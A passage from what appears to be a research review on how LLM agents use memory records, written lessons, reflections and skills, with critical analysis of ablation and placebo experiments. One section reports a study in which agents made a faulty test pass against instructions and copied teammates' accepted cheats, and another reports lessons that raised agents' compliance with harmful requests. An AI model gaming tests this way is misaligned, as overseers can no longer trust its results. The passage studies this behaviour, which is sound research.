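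So the agent relies on the content of the outputs it retrieves, but it is less certain that its errors compound. Xiong and colleagues treat the widening gap as a sign that errors pass from record to record, and they write that the agent may even amplify them. But the store begins with 180 correct records, and as the agent adds its own, they make up a growing share of what it retrieves. That alone would widen the gap, even if no error were ever passed on a second time. To show compounding, researchers would have to follow a particular mistake from one record to the next and check whether it grew.

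In the other experiment, the researchers added random noise (mean 0, variance 5) to the paths in the initial records and ran the agent on the first 500 situations without letting it save anything. Performance dropped rapidly. Because the agent saved nothing, a feedback loop can't explain the drop, and reading damaged records was harmful by itself.

A variance of 5 is a standard deviation of about 2.2, so if the noise was independent in each of the two directions, it moved an average point by about 2.8 metres. (The chart's caption describes the noise as an error of 5, which would be larger.) A path counts as a failure at 2.5 metres, so an agent that copied a noisy record exactly would usually fail even when the old situation was identical to the new one.

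An agent could also fail because a jagged path confused it, without copying that path. The researchers knew what noise they had added to each record, so they could have checked whether the agent's new path was off in the same direction. That would have come close to proving that it copied, but they report only the success rate. Both experiments therefore show that agents rely on the stored outputs and that bad outputs do harm, but not that an agent repeats the particular mistake it reads.

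### Records that match the task but don't help

A correct record can still be a poor guide. Suppose a clinician asks how many patients with sepsis died, and the agent's memory contains correct code for finding how many patients who died did not have sepsis. The two questions share almost all their words, so a similarity search ranks the record highly, but they need different code.

Xiong and colleagues call this problem misaligned experience replay, but the definition changed between versions of their paper. The preprint uses the term for records that resemble the current task but have outputs unlike the agent's, so that the agent has to fall back on its own reasoning. The abstract of the 2026 version refers instead to "seemingly correct executions" that have limited or even misleading value as examples. The preprint's definition fits an agent that can't use the sepsis code and writes its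 own, whereas the later one fits an agent that is misled by the sepsis code, copying it and getting the wrong number.

The proposed remedy is to judge a record by what happens after the agent reads it. Suppose that the agent has retrieved a record $n$ times, and that $\Phi_m$ scores the result of the $m$-th task on which it did so. Once $n$ reaches about five, the system deletes the record if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \Phi_m \le \beta$$

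With the strict evaluator, the threshold $\beta$ for health records was 0.7. (The driving agent used the average path error instead, and deleted records when it exceeded 5.) The same evaluator decides what to save and what to delete, and the preprint reports these success rates before and after deletion, in percent:

| Evaluator | Health records | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 38.89 → 42.65 | 50.94 → 51.81 | 63.33 → 67.67 |
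| Automatic | 31.35 → 32.04 | 37.04 → 34.02 | 60.67 → 53.08 |

Deletion helped when the evaluator had the correct answers. The driving gain of less than one point is too small to distinguish from chance, but the other two gains are larger than sampling error would usually produce. With the automatic evaluator, deletion lowered intrusion accuracy by more than 7 points, probably because an evaluator that makes mistakes also deletes good records. Ida's figures for the strict evaluator show similar gains for the three original agents, with intrusion detection rising from 85.40% to 89.60%. RegAgent fell slightly, from 70.95% to 69.80%.

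The 2026 abstract describes the results of later tasks as "free quality labels" for stored memory. These labels require no extra effort only where someone is already checking the agent's work, since the strict evaluator needs the correct answer to every task. They are also rough, because the health-records agent reads four records at a time, and all four lose credit when it fails. A record that the agent retrieves only for hard questions will look useless even if it helps, because the rule counts successes without estimating how the agent would have done without the record.

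As evidence that misaligned replay exists, the preprint shows that outputs resembled the deleted records less than the surviving ones, although the tasks were about equally similar. The comparison is partly circular because the rule deletes records that were retrieved for later tasks that went badly. With the strict filter, the agent's saved runs have correct answers, so wrong outputs on those later tasks will tend to differ from them whatever caused the failure.

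Removing records that the agent had stopped using shrank the stores much further. When the researchers combined this with deletion by past usefulness, the health-records agent kept 248 records instead of 1,012 and scored 42.88%. The preprint's formula would delete a record only if it failed both tests, but the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone. This fits Ida's description, in which the rule deletes a record that fails either test.

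### The models behind these results

Most of the preprint's experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers repeated some of the driving experiments with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw the same trends. All three models date from 2024, and newer models are much better at solving such tasks without an example, so the size of these effects may have changed.

Memory stores may fill up with harmful records less readily than the save-everything results suggest. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested a later model, gpt-5-mini, on ALFWorld, the simulated household. The agent did better with memory than without it, but the choice of rule for discarding old records from a size-limited store made no clear difference. Reddy concludes that ordinary ALFWorld does not naturally produce the "memory pollution" that such rules are meant to prevent. When Reddy added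 pollution artificially by making 75% of the entries synthetic distractors, the share of relevant records among the top five retrieved from a store without a size limit fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. This result measures only retrieval, so it doesn't show what the agent does with the irrelevant records.

### Following another agent's example

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared right answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) provides this kind of evidence for much newer models. Its agents read other agents' work, so the experiments test imitation within a team and are only indirect evidence about how an agent uses its own memory.

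Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong value for that one input. In the team conditions, agents could open a file with their teammates' submissions from the previous round, usually labelled accepted or rejected.

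Agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 agents to cheat even with nothing in the file. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. With none, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents, 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents and 9% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated. With one, the shares were 96%, 58% and 86%.

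Vaid controlled what the file contained, so these increases can't have occurred just because similar tasks tend to have similar answers. The agents mainly copied the method. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. A plagiarism detector like the one Xiong and colleagues used for health records might give such code a low score, even though the example had changed what the agent did.

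In one pair of conditions, Vaid presented the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was presented as their own. This comes close to testing an agent's own memory, but the "own" attempt was planted rather than written by the agent.

In a separate comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats that an agent wrote, while only 11 of 84 copied cheats that the experimenters wrote. If models more readily follow text that a model produced, that might help explain why AgentDriver eventually did better with its own saved paths than with the correct ones. Ida tentatively suggests that the human driver's path is not always the best, but the benchmark scores each path by its distance from the human driver's, so a better path would not score higher for being better.

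Labels reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Memory systems that keep failed runs as warnings face a similar risk, because a failed run also shows the agent how to do what it is supposed to avoid.

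Not all models show this tendency. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The amount of cheating also depends on the problem. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second.

Vaid also tested what carries over to a new problem when the file is empty. When agents stayed in the same conversation and could still see their earlier work, 70% of those that had encountered an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that chance alone could produce with 168 agents in each group.

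## Do agents use short written lessons as they use full records?

Written notes had a weak effect in Vaid's last comparison, and Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied whether agents use their own memory faithfully. Altering trajectories usually lowered the success rate, while altering lessons often changed little, even when the agent had no trajectories to use instead.

They tested the four systems below, and mostly compared overall success rates, not individual decisions.

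| System | What the agent reads | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Lessons and up to six successful trajectories | HotpotQA, ALFWorld, WebShop | GPT-4o and seven Qwen3 models |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | A sheet of strategies and three similar past questions with the agent's answers | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (physics and engineering), AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), Game of 24 | GPT-4o |
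| ReasoningBank | Three lessons | WebArena | Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B |
| G-Memory | Lessons and trajectories, shared among a team | ALFWorld, FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B-A22B |

These are the ten models in the preprint. Zhao and colleagues report 13 models in their abstract for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the work in 2026. They report nine environments in both versions.

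### Altering trajectories and altering lessons

With GPT-4o in ExpeL, removing the trajectories lowered success on most tasks. Keeping their heading with nothing under it, or replacing them with trajectories from unrelated tasks, had a similar effect. Success stayed close to its original level when the lessons were deleted, corrupted, or replaced with irrelevant remarks or meaningless filler. Dynamic Cheatsheet showed the same pattern, except on the science and engineering questions, where GPT-4o was about equally sensitive to changes in either kind of memory.

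The clearest numbers come from G-Memory. Its agents read trajectories from reference runs that people selected in advance and from runs that the team recorded as it worked. With its memory intact, Qwen3-235B-A22B solved 78.4% of the household tasks in ALFWorld (105 of 134). When Zhao and colleagues replaced the reference runs with irrelevant ones, it solved 47.8% (41 fewer tasks). When they replaced the lessons with filler, it solved 77.6% (one fewer task than with its memory intact).

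Blanking the team's own recorded runs lowered the success rate by 6.8 percentage points, or nine tasks. If the runs are independent, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so this drop is much weaker evidence than the loss of 41 tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, altering either kind of trajectory clearly lowered success in ALFWorld but had less effect on FEVER.

Zhao and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the ExpeL tests on six Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights. The larger models solved more tasks, but at every size, altering the trajectories lowered success, while altering the lessons barely changed it. All six models belong to one family, so the result is little evidence of how size affects models from other developers.

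The comparison between the two kinds of memory is also uneven. An ExpeL agent reads up to six past runs on HotpotQA and up to two in ALFWorld, so blanking them removes far more text than blanking a few sentences of advice. Past runs also show what a valid command looks like, so an agent without them may fail because it formats its commands badly, even if its strategy is sound.

Irrelevant replacements aren't equally misleading either. A trajectory from an unrelated task contains steps that an agent might imitate, whereas the remark "Literature contains various genres and styles" suggests no action. A fairer test would put the same fact, such as the location of a lamp, in a trajectory for one agent and in a lesson for another, then change that fact in both.

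Some lessons may also have repeated what the trajectories contained. In the Game of 24, for example, a retrieved past answer might already include the Python program that searches all combinations. GPT-4o could then copy the program from that answer even after the researchers blanked the strategy sheet, which would make the sheet look useless.

### When lessons are the only memory

ReasoningBank's agents read lessons but no past runs, so testing them avoids this overlap. Zhao and colleagues ran it on four WebArena sites: the shop (187 tasks), the content management system (182), the forum (106) and a map site (109). With Gemini-2.5-Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four. Corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant text or filler made a negligible difference, and sometimes success rose slightly. Changing the lessons' content had similarly little effect with Qwen3-14B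 and Qwen3-32B.

The researchers conclude that the lessons help, but not because agents use their content faithfully. They suggest that the gain may come from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. If so, competition from trajectories cannot be the main reason that agents make little use of lessons.

How strong this evidence is depends on the size of the gain that the filler has to match. In the original tests of ReasoningBank, Ouyang and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Flash with and without the memory on WebArena, leaving out the map site because of technical problems. On the three sites that both studies used, the results were as follows, in percent:

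| Site | No memory | ReasoningBank | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 39.0 | 49.7 | 10.7 |
| Content management system | 44.5 | 51.1 | 6.6 |
| Forum | 55.7 | 67.0 | 11.3 |

The standard error of the difference in success between two independent runs is 6 to 7 percentage points on the 106 forum tasks and about 5 on the 187 shop tasks. If the advice in the lessons accounted for half the gain, replacing it with filler would lower success by roughly 5 points on either site, a drop that would be easy to miss in a single comparison. Because results were similar across several sites and three models, the advice is unlikely to account for most of the gain, but it could still account for a smaller part.

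Lessons can also reduce the number of steps an agent takes. Ouyang and colleagues found that the memory shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's runs from an average of 9.7 steps to 8.3 across all the sites they tested. Repeating the filler test and counting steps would show whether the content of the lessons saves steps on tasks the agent would have solved anyway.

### Lessons that are vague or don't fit the task

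Zhao and colleagues propose three causes for the weak effect of lessons, and the first is the lessons themselves. Many contain only general advice, or assumptions that don't fit the page in front of the agent. The evidence is their breakdown of the WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. Besides distraction and overreliance, it has a third category, premature inference, in which the agent jumps to a conclusion without checking. The ranges below cover the four sites:

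| Model | Distraction | Overreliance | Premature inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19–45% | 27–33% | 23–50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62–79% | 8–13% | 13–29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61–87% | 0–11% | 7–39% |

The two Qwen3 models mostly lost sight of the goal, while Gemini's failures were spread more evenly. The three types add up to 100% on every site, apart from rounding, so the table has no category for failures that had nothing to do with the lessons. There were probably some. The agents chose their words partly at random, at a temperature setting of 0.7, so a second run could fail by chance. (The paper also describes the decoding as "greedy", which would mean no random choice.)

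Two of the printed examples show that it is hard to attribute a failure to a particular lesson. In one, a user asks for the names and prices of a shop's Anker chargers. The agent with lessons types "Anker chargers" into the search box and sees only unrelated products. It cites a lesson about incomplete search results and tells the user that the results contain no Anker chargers. The agent without lessons types the same words, presses Enter and finds chargers from $8.99 to $59.99.

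Zhao and colleagues classify this as overreliance. But in the steps they print, the agent with lessons never presses Enter, which seems to be why the search failed and the products were unrelated. The lesson may still have affected how the agent responded to the failed search.

In the other example, the agent has to find the most recent "processing" order. With lessons in its prompt, it reports a cancelled order, although it has noticed the cancellation. The researchers call this premature inference from prior patterns, but the reasoning they print doesn't mention a lesson. Without lessons, the agent reports an order with the status "Pending", and the evaluator accepts it. The two runs show very little about why the answers differ.

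### Weak influence inside the model

The second proposed cause is that the model relies more on the text closest to its current decision than on the lessons. The evidence comes from gradient-based attribution, which Zhao and colleagues ran on ExpeL agents in ALFWorld. For Qwen3-32B, lessons had low attribution scores in every layer, whether the researchers left them intact, corrupted them or replaced them with irrelevant text. Past trajectories had moderate scores, and the current trajectory dominated the later layers. The smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

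Altered lessons, especially irrelevant ones, sometimes caused a small rise in the early layers that then faded. The researchers interpret this as the model briefly responding to the changed text without using it in its decision. Not using the text would be a defect if it contained something the agent needed. But a model should give little weight to vague advice, so the first cause alone would produce low scores.

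Someone could separate the two explanations by planting a lesson that contains a fact the agent needs and cannot find elsewhere. If the lesson's score stayed low and the agent failed, the problem would lie in how the model handles lessons. If the score rose and the agent succeeded, the original lessons were probably too vague. The scores would also have to cover the agent's earlier steps.

### Tasks where neither kind of memory matters

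The third proposed cause is that models already know enough to do some tasks without help from memory. Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL on 100 questions from each of two sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, whose answers require combining several facts. The scores are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

| Memory | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | Musique, Qwen3-32B | Musique, Qwen3-14B |
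|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62 | 60 | 48 | 37 |
| Trajectories emptied | 65 | 58 | 43 | 42 |
| Trajectories shuffled | 63 | 55 | 46 | 42 |
| Trajectories irrelevant | 63 | 60 | 47 | 41 |
| Lessons emptied | 63 | 60 | 47 | 34 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 58 | 44 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 59 | 45 | 40 |
| Lessons replaced with filler | 64 | 56 | 45 | 44 |

No alteration changed a score by more than 7 points, which is about one standard error for the difference between two independent runs on 100 questions. Altering trajectories had as little effect as altering lessons. The gap between the two kinds of memory therefore applies to some tasks, most clearly the household ones, rather than to agents in general.

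The researchers conclude that both models rely on what they learned in training. But Qwen3-32B got 38 of the 2Wiki questions and 52 of the Musique questions wrong, so its knowledge was far from sufficient. Past runs on other questions may not have contained the missing facts. Every row in the table also leaves one kind of memory intact, and if both kinds provide the same information, altering only one will have little effect. A run without any memory would directly test whether the models rely on their training.

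### What the success rates leave out

The failure percentages suggest how many opposite changes cancel out in the overall success rates. Zhao and colleagues give only percentages, but each must come from a whole number of tasks. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the smallest numbers that fit are 31 failures on the shop, 22 on the content management system, 15 on the forum and 16 on the map site. In total, at least 84 of the 584 tasks went from solved without lessons to failed with them.

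Gemini still had a higher success rate with lessons on every site. If the counts and the success rates come from the same runs, more than 84 tasks must have changed from failure to success with lessons, and at least 29% of outcomes differed between the two conditions. That share is much larger than the net gain, though an unknown part of it is due to chance.

The same runs could show whether the content of the lessons caused the failures. If the agent solved most of those 84 tasks again when it read filler, the content probably caused many of them. If it still failed the tasks, the cause was more likely something that filler and lessons share, such as the heading.

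An agent can also understand a lesson that makes no difference, because it would have followed the advice anyway. In the charger example, one lesson recommends using the search function with precise keywords, but the agent that saw the lesson and the agent that didn't both search for "Anker chargers". Corrupting that lesson would probably change nothing, and neither would corrupting a lesson the agent ignored, so the study's data cannot show whether a lesson was redundant or ignored. Distinguishing the two would require a lesson that recommends something the agent would not otherwise do.

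Cases where lessons caused failures count against the idea that agents ignore them. The abstract's claim that agents "disregard or misinterpret" lessons allows for such cases.

The study's ReasoningBank results show that overshadowing by trajectories isn't the only reason lessons lose their effect, and its Qwen3 results show that the problem isn't limited to very small models. These results don't establish that agents fail to understand lessons, or that the content of lessons has no effect on their actions.

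### Lessons that made agents less safe

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, the same group (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had ReasoningBank agents collect lessons from harmless tasks only. They then gave the agents harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge how often the agents carried them out. They found a large change in behaviour that ordinary success rates would not have revealed.

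On BrowserART, a set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the requests without lessons and 51% with them. When the researchers replaced the lessons with descriptive detail of the same length, added to the agent's standing instructions, the rate was 38%. They tested five models on both BrowserART and SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks. Lessons raised the rate in all ten comparisons, by between 2.6 and 16 percentage points. With the added detail instead, the rates ranged from 3.3 points below the original ones to 3 points above.

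So a longer prompt does not explain the effect. The heading above the lessons might, since the comparison removed both the heading and the lessons. Putting filler under the same heading would test this. But with GPT-4o, retrieving more lessons led to more unsafe behaviour, which is hard to attribute to the heading alone.

Zhao and colleagues also examined cases where lessons turned a safe response unsafe. They attribute most of these to lessons that show the agent how to carry out steps, such as opening something and placing an object inside, but not when to refuse. In their account, the content matters because these lessons encourage action in general. Still, someone reading a harmless note about opening drawers would have little reason to expect it to make the agent more willing to follow harmful instructions.

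The paper also uses gradient-based attribution to support its claim that the lessons drive the unsafe behaviour. The faithfulness study used the same kind of attribution to argue that lessons have little influence. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the first concerns ReasoningBank agents facing harmful requests and the second concerns ExpeL agents doing household tasks with past runs in their prompts. But low attribution scores in one system don't show that lessons have little influence in general.

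### Lessons on request

If agents ignore lessons partly because the lessons arrive when they aren't needed, letting agents decide when to read them should help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* with a method called ExpWeaver. The agent's instructions mention that it may consult past experience. When the agent writes a special marker in its reasoning, the system retrieves lessons for the current step.

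To test whether the content of the requested lessons matters, the researchers sometimes returned nothing when the agent asked. In another condition, they supplied real lessons at random steps, about as often as the agent would have requested them. These are the success rates for ReasoningBank, in percent:

| Model and task | Lessons on request | Nothing on request | Lessons at random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
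| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 73.37 | 71.64 | 68.46 |
| Qwen3-32B, WebShop | 59.66 | 54.56 | 49.94 |
| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 45.33 | 43.00 | 44.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ALFWorld | 91.79 | 86.57 | 84.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, WebShop | 53.33 | 50.92 | 48.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, HotpotQA | 55.00 | 53.00 | 52.00 |

Withholding the lessons lowered success in all six rows, by between 1.7 and 5.2 points. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all six going in the same direction. This suggests that agents get some benefit from lessons they ask for. Whether the advice itself helps is still unknown, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test returning filler instead of lessons, and filler had done very well in the earlier ReasoningBank test.

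In five of the six rows, the agent succeeded less often when it received real lessons at random steps than when it received nothing at the steps it chose. Unrequested lessons may therefore distract the agent, which again would mean that it doesn't ignore them.

Stronger models requested stored lessons less often. In ALFWorld with ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B averaged 2.17 requests per task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.82 and GPT-5.2 0.00. GPT-5.2 also averaged 0.00 on WebShop and HotpotQA. This is consistent with capable models often not needing the lessons, though a model could also fail to identify when it needs them. Even sensible lessons cannot explain a model's success if it never requests them.

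### When the past runs come from a different kind of task

Full records have an obvious advantage when the old task resembles the new one. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents when the tasks differed. It used six benchmarks, ranging from short programming puzzles to machine-learning research, and for each one the agent could retrieve memories only from the other five. In one condition, the agent read the commands and results of three past runs. In another, it read three general lessons, written without file names or other specifics.

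With gpt-5-mini, the agent solved 52.3% of tasks without memory, 53.4% with past runs and 56.0% with lessons, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The scores on the separate benchmarks imply that the agent solved 257, 262 and 275 of 491 tasks. Lessons therefore led past runs by 13 tasks, a gap that chance could produce. Lessons also raised the overall score for two other models, by 2.6 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 for Qwen3-Coder.

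Kim and colleagues explain that lessons transfer habits such as inspecting the code first and checking the result, while past runs contain details that can mislead the agent in a different setting. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the agent solved 31.5% without memory, 27.0% with past runs and 36.0% with lessons. These tests compared whole memories and included no placebo text, so they don't show whether the advice itself produced the gain.

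These results also measure how useful a memory is, not how much the agent relies on it. If past runs lowered the Terminal-Bench score because the agent copied steps that didn't fit the task, then it did rely on those runs. That would be consistent with the faithfulness study's finding that agents depend more on trajectories than on lessons, even though the lessons were more useful here.

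## Does the content of a lesson matter, or would any text or another try do?

An agent that reads a lesson and then succeeds may have succeeded because of the extra try or the extra text in its prompt, not the advice. Researchers can check for the effect of the extra try by letting an agent retry without notes, and of the extra text by giving it placebo text.

### Trying again without notes

An agent that learns nothing still solves more tasks if it can keep trying until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $T$ attempts is

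$$1-(1-p)^T$$

so an agent with a 20% chance per attempt has a 74% chance of solving the task within six.

The ALFWorld baseline of Shinn and colleagues also retried, so it controlled for the effect of another try. On HotpotQA, they report that without reflections, none of their agents ever solved a question it had failed on the first trial, even though the sampling was partly random. That is surprising, because GPT-4 with a search tool failed 61 of the 100 questions at first. If each had even a 5% chance of success on a retry, the chance of solving none of them in a round of retries would be below 5%.

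Two ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) give some evidence that the reflections themselves helped. In the first, the agent received the correct Wikipedia passages, so it only had to reason about them. Adding a reflection to the record of its last attempt raised accuracy by 8 points compared with the record alone. In the second, GPT-4 alone solved 60% of 50 hard Rust programming problems. It still solved 60% when it wrote and ran its own tests and then tried again without a reflection. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, apparently because it couldn't tell when its program was already right and kept editing it. With both, it solved 68%.

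On 50 problems, an 8-point difference is four problems, and the standard error of a difference between two independent runs is nearly 10 points. Writing a reflection also gives the model an extra round of reasoning about its failure, and neither ablation separates the effect of this extra reasoning from the effect of reading the reflection afterwards.

Shinn and colleagues attribute Reflexion's failure on WebShop to the precise and varied searches the shop requires. In *Retroformer* (2023), training the model that writes the reflections added only 4 points on WebShop after four retries.

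### Equal budgets

*Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis and Arora, 2025) compared Reflexion with three prompting methods that keep no notes, giving each method the same budget in dollars. The three were asking for the answer directly, chain-of-thought (the model reasons step by step) and tree-of-thoughts (the model explores and scores several lines of reasoning). Each method attempted every task in a set, then retried the unsolved ones until none were left or the money ran out. The tasks were 100 Game of 24 puzzles, 161 HumanEval programs and 100 HotpotQA questions.

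With GPT-4o-mini, direct answers and chain-of-thought beat Reflexion and tree-of-thoughts on all three sets. Chain-of-thought with plain retries solved 94% of the puzzles, and at a more random setting it solved all of them with half the budget. With Llama-3.3-70B, the simpler methods did about as well as the others or better, except that tree-of-thoughts slightly outperformed chain-of-thought on HotpotQA.

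Measuring the budget in dollars explains much of this. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. A plain retry sends the same prompt again, while Reflexion adds the cost of writing each reflection, at the higher price, and of reading the stored ones on later attempts. Reflexion compares better when the limit is on attempts rather than tokens. On the puzzles and HotpotQA, it led for the first few attempts before plain retries overtook it. On HumanEval, the simpler methods led from the start but levelled off, and Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to pass them with a larger budget.

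An agent that retries also needs to know when to stop. In the Game of 24, it can check its answer by doing the arithmetic, but for HotpotQA the experiment compared answers with the hidden correct one, which an agent in real use wouldn't have. Reflexion's HotpotQA results depend on the same check.

### Retries with newer models

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, repeated the comparison with three 2026 models and tighter controls. For each task, every method shares the same first attempt. If it fails, each method has up to five more. The tasks were 100 WebShop requests and 640 short computer-control tasks from a set called MiniWoB. Besides Reflexion, the researchers adapted Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, a system that keeps a growing "playbook" of advice. Both normally carry advice between tasks, but here they kept notes only on failures at the current one. The table gives the percentage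 of tasks solved within six attempts:

| Tasks and model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
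| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 |

Every kind of notes did better than plain retrying in some rows and worse in others. Reflexion failed on WebShop in 2023, but it gained 16 points there with GPT-5.4 nano (95% confidence interval 8 to 25), so the environment does not always prevent it from helping. Dynamic Cheatsheet's losses with GLM-4.7-FlashX were also too large to attribute to chance.

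In another experiment, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini agents write a reflection after each failure and varied how often the agents saw their reflections. On HotpotQA, agents that always saw them ended at 49%, while agents that never did rose from 36% on the first attempt to 50%. Retrying alone thus gained 14 points, more than the 12 points that Shinn and colleagues had credited to reflections with GPT-4. In ALFWorld, agents reached 76.1% when they saw their reflections and 74.6% when they did not. This gap is far smaller than the 22 points in Shinn and colleagues' 2023 study, which used an older model and allowed twice as many trials.

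The highest ALFWorld score, 81.3%, came from agents that saw their reflections before a random three-quarters of their later attempts. Bai and colleagues infer that a reflection can help with the next attempt but can also keep the agent fixed on one explanation of what went wrong. They point out that 15 ALFWorld tasks were solved only when agents saw reflections before every later attempt, and 13 only when agents never saw any. But two sets of retries without reflections would also differ on some tasks, so these counts don't show how much difference the reflections made.

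Their own method has a model list several strategies and divide the remaining attempts among them. It beat plain retrying in all six rows, by 1.6 to 17 points, although both gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. Notes on failures can evidently help more than another try. But a retrying agent lacks advice and also has a shorter prompt, and none of these experiments gave it irrelevant text to make up the difference.

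### Irrelevant skills of the same length

Two studies from July 2026 did include such a control, for skills rather than reflections. Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, assembled a library of 216,938 skills and tested it on programming and data-processing tasks with automatic checks. Each model answered with no skill, with three skills found by keyword search, or with three irrelevant skills of matching length. These are the percentages solved:

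| Model | Tasks | No skill | Retrieved skills | Irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | 454 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 1,979 | 87 | 83 | 84 |
| gpt-5-mini | 499 | 93 | 91 | 91 |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 500 | 93 | 92 | 93 |

Claude-haiku-4.5 solved a net 77 fewer tasks when given the retrieved skills and 57 fewer when given irrelevant ones, so the irrelevant text did about three-quarters as much harm. Sha and colleagues conclude that the models already knew how to do these tasks, so the skills were redundant or distracting.

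Another possibility is that the retrieved skills were irrelevant too, so the experiment compared two placebos. The keyword search that retrieved them looked only at titles, and in a separate test on biomedical and other research protocols, its results included a guide to monitoring software.

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, avoided this problem by always supplying a skill for the right type of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, which nobody edited. The placebo was a guide to setting up office supplies, with the same layout and a length within 1% of the real skill's. Nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks three times in each condition, and the majority result counted. The percentages solved were:

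| Type of task | No skill | Matching skill | Office-supply guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 88.9 | 91.3 | 89.7 |
| Structured reports | 97.6 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| Data cleaning | 57.1 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| Statistics | 29.4 | 28.6 | 27.8 |
| All | 68.3 | 67.5 | 66.9 |

Overall, agents did 0.6 points better with the real skill than with the office-supply guide, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.4. Removing the worked examples or the reference notes from the skills made no reliable difference either.

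Some answers did follow the skills' content. One task asked the model to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The skill's notes recommended filling in missing numbers with the previous value and missing text with "UNKNOWN". With the notes in the prompt, the output followed them instead of the task, and failed. Huang suggests that such conflicts explain the drop in data cleaning. They can't explain most of it, because the office-supply guide contained no rules about data and still led to a net loss of six passes out of 126 data-cleaning results, compared with eight for the real skill.

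The experiment could also have failed to detect the benefit of a moderately useful skill. Only 17 of the 56 tasks were neither very easy nor very hard for the models, and Huang did not test a skill written by a human expert to check whether a good skill would improve results on these tasks. In SkillsBench, an earlier benchmark that Huang cites, human-curated skills raised success by 16.2 points, while model-written ones brought no overall benefit.

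### Rules that help on one task and hurt on another

A skill may do no better than a placebo on average because it helps with one type of task and harms another. Wang and colleagues used their random masking to look for such skills on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated consumer apps. One rule advised checking that each name in a note matches a single contact before requesting money through the payment app Venmo. They estimated that this rule raised success by 50 points on tasks about shared expenses and lowered it by 67 points on tasks within a single app, where the check wasted effort. Its average effect over all tasks was −3 points.

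The example is plausible, but the estimates behind it can be so noisy that a rule with no effect would show a similar gap between its best and worst tasks, as calculated earlier. The same problem affects the claim that over 90% of GPT-5.1's 103 skills vary by more than 40 points between tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their individual estimates lack statistical power.

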